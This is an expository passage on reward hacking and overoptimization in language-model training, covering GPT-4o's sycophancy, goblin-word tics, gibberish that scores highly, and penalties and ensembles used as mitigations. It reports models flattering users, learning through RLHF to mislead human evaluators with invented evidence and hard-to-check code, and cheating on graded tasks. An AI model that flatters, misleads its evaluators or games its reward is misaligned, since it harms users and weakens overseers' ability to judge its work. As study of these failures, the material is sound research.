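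OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

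Changing the weights of two rewards can reverse a habit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering phrase lowers the primary reward by one point and raises the user-feedback reward by two. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the phrase changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training makes it rarer. If the primary reward's weight drops to 60% and both rewards still score the phrase the same way, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training makes the phrase more common.

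### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

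The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction in training.

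### When a reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. In a simple case, the starting policy agrees with probability p, and every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correcting one. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy agrees with probability:

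p·e^g / (p·e^g + 1 − p)

If p is 30%, the probability of agreeing rises to 54% when agreement scores one point more and falls to 14% when it scores one point less. If a policy starts out agreeing 1% of the time, a one-point advantage raises that to only 2.7%, so a model that is already confident of the right answer becomes only slightly more sycophantic.

Real scores vary within each group, and strong optimization favors the highest-scoring answers. A few flattering answers with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

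Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so the overall effect depends on which questions people ask.

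They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They didn't test this, but in ChatGPT the people who write the prompts also give the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

There is good evidence that people approve of this behaviour. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

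### Flattery that was there before

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. It measured how often the models agreed with a user's stated opinion, validated a user too readily when giving personal advice, or gave up a correct answer when a user objected.

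Most of the sycophancy was present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. On every measure, each model's score at that point was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons (by an average of 4.2 percentage points), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. In personal advice, supervised fine-tuning raised the scores by 27 to 35 points, and preference training then changed them by no more than four.

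These mixed results fit the finding that reward models favour agreement on only some prompts. They don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because the open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, whereas OpenAI had added a reward based on its own users' ratings. They also don't rule out human approval as an earlier cause. Developers often fine-tune new models on answers from existing ones, and if the existing models had already learned to flatter, the new models could learn to flatter from those answers.

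### Goblins and gremlins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company noticed after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

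A bigger rise followed with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the word was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose instructions asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

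(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions could explain some of the difference, since a playful writer might well mention goblins. But mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Without this matching, the creature words could have seemed to raise the score if, for example, they appeared mostly in stories and stories scored well for other reasons.

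The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the difference or explain how the reward came to favour creatures.

Comparing answers to the same task doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. A stricter test would replace only the creature word and score the answer again, much as Zhang and colleagues removed only the bold text or list from an answer.

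In either case, training could have made the word more common, because it makes every part of a high-scoring answer more likely, including parts that didn't raise the score.

### How the habit outlived the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. It then tracked creature words during training, with and without those instructions, and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions rose from 100 to 500 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, they might rise from 1 to 5 without them. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely in one can also make it more likely in the other.

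Reusing the model's answers as training data probably spread the habit further. Some answers a model writes during reinforcement learning become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples learns directly from them to mention goblins, even if no reward favours it anymore. It then mentions goblins more often, and its answers may become examples in turn.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used these words more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples mentioned goblins and gremlins many times. OpenAI also found that its models overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

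For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users found this instruction before OpenAI explained it. The instruction suppressed the words without changing the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the creature references back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

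### How far other habits spread

Rewarded behaviour doesn't always spread so widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks, but in ordinary conversations it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It behaved worse on such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

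The cheating stayed tied to grading, but the goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions. This may be because a model can use a metaphor in almost any answer but can cheat only when there is something to cheat at. Training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which would work against the spread of bad behaviour, while probably nothing in OpenAI's training discouraged goblins.

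It is less clear whether models learn a more general tendency to produce whatever their grader rewards. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test for this in 2026. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate their result on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

A change in tone can affect accuracy too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning five models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on the original test prompts, and by 11.0 points when the prompt also stated a user's mistaken belief. So a developer who rewards only a friendly manner may also get more agreement with false claims.

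### Disclosures since the goblins

Wu and colleagues reviewed models from eight developers up to October 2026 and describe two more attempts to correct verbal habits. In September, OpenAI published a note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna that addressed stock terms, awkward phrasing and unimportant detail, with side-by-side examples. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22 and three days later replaced it with a less repetitive version under the same name, so anyone comparing answers from before and after the change would have been testing two different models.

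Flattery has also persisted. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Other habits are known mainly from users' reports. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described unprompted swearing that the writer, colleagues and some Reddit users had noticed. A handful of reports can't show how common the swearing was or whether a reward caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, may offer a more systematic approach. It proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, something OpenAI had to work out for the goblins after releasing the models.

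### A real preference and an accidental one

OpenAI could remove the goblins without taking away anything users had asked for. A more accurate evaluator, trained on enough playful answers with and without creatures, might have prevented them by learning that creatures don't make an answer more playful. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, because the word "goblin" was correlated with playfulness but didn't cause it.

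Predicting users' ratings more accurately would not have prevented the flattery. If users give flattering answers more thumbs-up ratings, an evaluator that predicts those ratings perfectly will still score flattery higher. OpenAI wanted advice that serves people well over time, which thumbs-up ratings don't measure, and collecting more of them would not have changed that. OpenAI needed different evidence, such as a direct test for sycophancy or a measure of long-term satisfaction.

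The two habits also escaped notice for different reasons. A goblin in one answer is harmless, and the pattern becomes obvious only across many conversations, like the repeated opening line in the story-writing experiment. Flattery can do harm in a single conversation, but the user being flattered may be the least likely to object, despite being in the best position to rate the answer.

### Whether approval makes wrong answers more convincing

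A person can enjoy flattery and still recognize it. Training on approval would be a worse problem if it also made errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 45 human evaluators.

In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. The researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model fitted to votes from LMArena, and another with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, a different model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could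 run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

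Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column includes only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the errors were.

The trained reading policy invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently. The original had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained policy and 540 on each from the original, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often.

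The reading experiment had a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories very short during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, so the policy could seldom work out the right answer. The reward models did not receive the story and could judge little beyond how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

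They then repeated the training in the LMArena setting with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report no reward hacking in this version, because accuracy did not fall as the proxy score rose. But by that definition, the main pattern in the 2024 results would not count as reward hacking either, since approval rose while accuracy hardly changed.

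In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the original study's other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that the original code for the programming setting cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They said that many training programs cut long texts, and that withholding the story simulated the situation of people who lack the time to check a long source. That is a realistic worry for specialist questions. However, the reading results only suggest that RLHF can make a policy more persuasive when neither the policy nor its evaluator can establish the truth. They don't show the same effect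 when both have the facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These results don't measure how many people the language deceived.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say feedback from a product's own users has already led to misleading behaviour in released systems, but they distinguish this from feedback from annotators, which the 2024 experiment was meant to represent.

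## Meaningless text that scores highly

Padding, flattery and bold text exaggerate things that people like, at least in small amounts, but strong optimization can also produce text that doesn't exaggerate anything people value. OpenAI published a partial example in 2020.

### Summaries that turned into rants

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. It used an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and varied the KL penalty to produce policies ranging from lightly to very heavily optimized. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the original posters' own.

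Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with lower human preference.

The published samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea full of swearing. All eight samples contain triple question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought" and a swear word.

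The summaries still give the gist of each post, though sometimes only very roughly. In one post, a person had left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement was spending all day watching Netflix. The summary is a complaint about an employee who keeps postponing a replacement, and it doesn't mention Netflix.

A KL divergence of 250 means that a typical summary had become e^250, or more than 10^108, times as likely as under the starting policy. Over about 50 tokens, that makes each token roughly 150 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling would need around 10^109 summaries per post to reach the same divergence, so only a method that changes the policy could have produced these summaries.

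The study's later reward models judged ordinary summaries well. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 79% of the time, compared with 84% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model chose the original 93% of the time. The reward model behind the rants was an earlier version, which may have done worse on these tests. Still, as with the story judges, judging ordinary text well does not seem to guarantee that a model will withstand overoptimization.

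### Every one-word answer to a question

A policy finds only some of the outputs that a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found the highest-scoring one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" by testing every token.

The study covered ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top 20 of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. All ten were built on one of two families of language models: Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. The tokens include words and parts of words in many languages, emojis, code fragments and control markers.

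Most of the top answers made sense. A small Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.6, and also gave high scores to "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first.

The two models differed more in what they scored lowest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for rape and murder, while the Llama-based one gave them mostly to code fragments. Both also scored some ordinary words for minority groups very low, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear often in the rejected answers used for training, so the models learned to give them low scores in any context.

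For another Llama-based model from this developer, "LOVE" scored highest, but an end-of-text marker came second, and three code fragments were also in the top 20. The other nine models' top 20 answers were almost all ordinary words, so high-scoring nonsense was rare among one-token answers.

### How far the models disagreed

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where users choose which of two things they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items taken from Wikipedia. The researchers had each reward model score the same items as answers to a similar question.

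They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a correlation for rankings. Ignoring ties, two rankings with a correlation of τ put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models, which corresponds to agreement on about 78% of pairs, and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, or about 65%.

The website's users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320th. "Unconditional love" ranked first for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures of the items, so some disagreement between them and the models is expected. Disagreement among the models is a bigger problem, because developers often treat high-ranking reward models as interchangeable.

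Part of a reward model's score reflects the language model it was built from rather than the human comparisons it was trained on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models with 54 versions of the question. When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The difference remained when both kinds had learned from identical preference data, and it was also present in the original language models' word probabilities before any preference training.

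The scores also favoured common words. This effect remained in some models after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was. It may be another trace of the original language model, which learned to predict common words.

### Asking for the worst thing instead

Changing "greatest" to "best" barely changed the rankings. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher, as they should, but the new ranking wasn't an exact reversal of the old one. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both.

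The wording also affected which words' scores varied most. In most models, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones when the question was positive, but five of the ten showed the reverse when it asked about the worst thing. Labelers are usually asked which of two answers is better, and rarely which is worse. The researchers suggest that this may leave reward models less able to distinguish between bad answers, which is a problem if developers rely on these models to prevent harmful answers.

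### Longer answers found by search

There are too many longer answers to test them all, so Christian and colleagues used the small Gemma-based model's gradient to guide a search. For the original question, the search found "LOVE" surrounded by the symbols for bold text, which scored 9.0, compared with 4.6 for the word alone. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts people would prefer the version with the symbols about 99% of the time.

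When the researchers dropped the request for one word, the search found longer and stranger answers. An answer about the best thing ever scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" One about the worst thing ended "This famous response WINS!" Searches for the lowest scores mostly found jumbles of code. They call the high-scoring answers linguistic "superstimuli", by analogy with the pictures that other researchers generate to find out what an image-recognition network responds to.

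### Text with no meaning at all

Those answers still contain recognizable praise and good wishes, but Lambert gives an example of an early chatbot answer that just repeats the word "Javascript". In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that leading reward models scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, although random strings almost never scored that well. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a policy trained against a language-model judge collapsed to generic replies with no content, and the judge accepted about 90% of them as correct.

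### Exaggerated and alien high scorers

A padded answer and a string of gibberish can both score too highly, but for different reasons:

- An **exaggerated** high scorer has an unusual amount of a feature that predicts quality in ordinary data, such as length.
- An **alien** high scorer is unlike anything the evaluator was trained on, and its score doesn't come from a feature of that kind.

An output can be outside the training range without being alien. The 1,000-word answers in the answer-length example were outside it, but they scored highly because the evaluator extended a pattern learned from people's choices. A gibberish string's high score has no such basis in people's choices. Manheim and Garrabrant's term "extremal Goodhart" covers both cases.

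In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish exploits of surface features, such as length and flattery, from exploits of the evaluator's blind spots. But they group the blind-spot exploits with concealed errors, which can occur in ordinary text.

A simplified evaluator shows how strange text can score highly when random text doesn't. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and 100 of these features never differ between the answers people compared. Training changes a weight only when the two answers differ in that feature, so these 100 weights keep their starting values. Suppose each of these weights is +0.3 or −0.3 at random, and strange text can set each feature to +1 or −1.

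| Strange text | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 |
| Every feature matched to its weight | 100 × 0.3 = +30 |
| The same matched text, scored by a second evaluator with its own random weights | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 |

In random text the effects mostly cancel out, but optimization can find text in which they all raise the score. A second evaluator with different weights would not score that text highly. Both would give a very long answer a high score if both had learned to favour length. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, and two evaluators built on the same language model may start with some of the same weights.

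### Mixed cases

The overoptimized summaries partly exaggerate features of good summaries. They are long, and the study's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was biased towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the shorter version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The summaries also describe a problem and ask for help, as good summaries of such posts often do. But their misspellings and stock phrases don't exaggerate anything found in a good summary.

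The searched answers about the best thing ever are also mixed, since their warmth and bold text are exaggerated but their broken grammar is closer to alien. Some other cases fit neither description well. The empty replies that the judge accepted were generic but not strange, and the numbers written into pictures of turtles were a kind of evidence that is often reliable in ordinary pictures but was misleading here.

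### How to tell them apart

One way to test whether an output is exaggerated is to change a single feature, as in the formatting tests, but in small steps. If the output is exaggerated, the score should rise steadily as the feature goes from ordinary to extreme amounts, and people should also prefer more of the feature within the ordinary range. For the Reddit summaries, a researcher could correct the spelling, then remove the stock phrases, then shorten the text, and see which change lowers the score most.

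Another approach is to score the output with a second evaluator. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, and used a third, larger reward model as the gold model. For ordinary answers, the gap between the first two models' scores had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05). For strange answers they found by searching for such gaps, the correlation was −0.70, meaning that larger gaps went with lower gold scores.

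The stronger correlation arises partly because they found those answers by searching for ones that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored low, and a low score from the second is itself a sign of poor quality. Even so, the approach revealed real flaws in widely used reward models, which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

Comparing evaluators' scores isn't a reliable way to identify alien outputs. Evaluators can disagree about features that are common in ordinary text, as the four in the formatting tests did about emojis, and two evaluators can agree on an alien output if they share a flaw.

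*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, in tests with four language models on 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward stood out as outliers in the internal representation of InfoRM, a reward model designed to discard information irrelevant to human preference. However, this may not separate meaningless text from exaggerations of something people want, such as caution. *InfoRM* (2024), which introduced the reward model, counted both excessive caution and repetitive, meaningless text as overoptimized.

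*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that, among the highest-scoring replies, the score did little to separate good ones from those that exploited the evaluator through flattery or length, but the reward model's internal representation separated them clearly. An unusual internal representation can therefore indicate an exaggerated output as well as an alien one, and telling which it is would still require changing the output's features one at a time.

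## Methods that limit exploitation and how well they work

Length corrections and ArtifactReward each target a known flaw in an evaluator. Developers also need protection against flaws they haven't found yet. The general methods researchers have tested can delay overoptimization considerably, but none reliably prevents it.

### Staying close to the starting policy

An evaluator is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, so a developer can try to keep the policy's outputs similar to that data. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to image generators in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*. Even a weak penalty on KL divergence from the original generator excludes images that generator could never produce, because any nonzero probability of producing them would make the divergence infinite.

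Language models give almost any text some probability, however small, so a KL penalty penalizes strange text without excluding it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can be too small. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and their result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The probability of a light-tailed error, such as a normally distributed one, falls at least exponentially with its size. The probability of a heavy-tailed error falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that average within the limit.

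Suppose, for example, that a fraction 1/t³ of the starting policy's answers have an error above t points. Among those answers, the average error is 1.5t. A new policy gives them a fraction p = 10/t of the time and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 points, whatever the value of t. With q = 1/t³, the KL divergence is:

KL = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

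| Error threshold t | Share of answers before | Share after | KL divergence | Rise in average score | Largest possible rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.2 |

The last column assumes that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and uses the limit σ√(2K) from the argument about data and distance. As t grows, the policy gives extreme answers less often and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The score stays 15 points higher, but true quality ends up no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

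### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. It also matters only if real scores have heavy tails, so Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

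Researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with the larger model. The best one was so improbable that outputting it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, more than best-of-60,000 sampling produces. Doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might find worse cases.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality, but it makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that the evaluator overrates. Average quality stays within one standard deviation of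 where it started, however strongly a developer selects for high scores.

Two simple protections against heavy tails are to keep the reward within fixed limits, such as 0 to 1, or to cap how many times more likely any answer may become. With a cap of 100, the one-in-a-trillion answers in the table could occur at most once in 10 billion. Limiting the reward has a drawback if true outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with a limited reward would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

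### An alternative to KL divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the multiple itself:

χ² = average of (p_optimized(output) / p_start(output) − 1)

In the table above, it would be about 10,000 in the first row and 1,000,000 in the last. It rises as the policy relies on rarer answers, while KL divergence falls.

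Chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true quality among the starting policy's answers, and measure both gains in standard deviations:

gain in quality ≥ (gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.38, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any quality gain because it is smaller than the subtracted term, 0.6.

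Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a chatbot, with a large reward model standing in for true quality. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. This difference is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation across runs (0.27) and much smaller than the benefit of using either penalty. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true score, which a real developer can't see. A KL penalty seems to work much like stopping early, so an unpenalized run stopped early enough might have done about as well.

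The choice of penalty matters more when a policy takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the policy's actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the actions produced policies no better than the starting one, while penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached, including glucose levels, produced much better ones. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

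How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much of the preference data is relevant. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) accounts for this in deriving the √(min(log M, K)) law by multiplying M by the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If that share is 1%, the KL divergence that 300,000 comparisons can support falls from 13.3 to 8.7.

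### Combining several evaluators

An ensemble is a group of evaluators whose scores a developer combines. If each has different flaws, an output that exploits one should get ordinary scores from the others. The experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five reward models trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer. They compared three ways to combine the scores, which two invented answers can illustrate:

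| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

One faulty score is enough to put answer A first by the mean, but the other two rules choose B.

With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting the variance among its scores prevented any decline in the gold score, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the improvement.

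Running five models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three scoring layers did about as well as three separate models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

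For summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model preferred the result to the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single evaluator. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five different runs to 90%. The ensembles also reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning, but some habits spread anyway:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in the preference data and in about half of the answers after training.
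- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

### Why evaluators share errors

Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn many of the same patterns. If every model in an ensemble overvalues length, for example, their scores for a padded summary will be similarly inflated, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

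Suppose each evaluator's error has a shared part and an individual part, both with a variance of 1. The total variance is 2 for one evaluator and 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for the average of five. Adding more evaluators can't bring it below 1, the variance of the shared part. Ensembles should therefore help most against alien outputs, whose high scores depend on errors specific to one network, and least against exaggerated outputs.

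The bias toward lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers. Perhaps the evaluators acquired it from pretraining, as reward models acquire some of their word preferences. Using different seeds doesn't remove such a bias if the pretraining data come from the same source.

### Retraining evaluators on exploits

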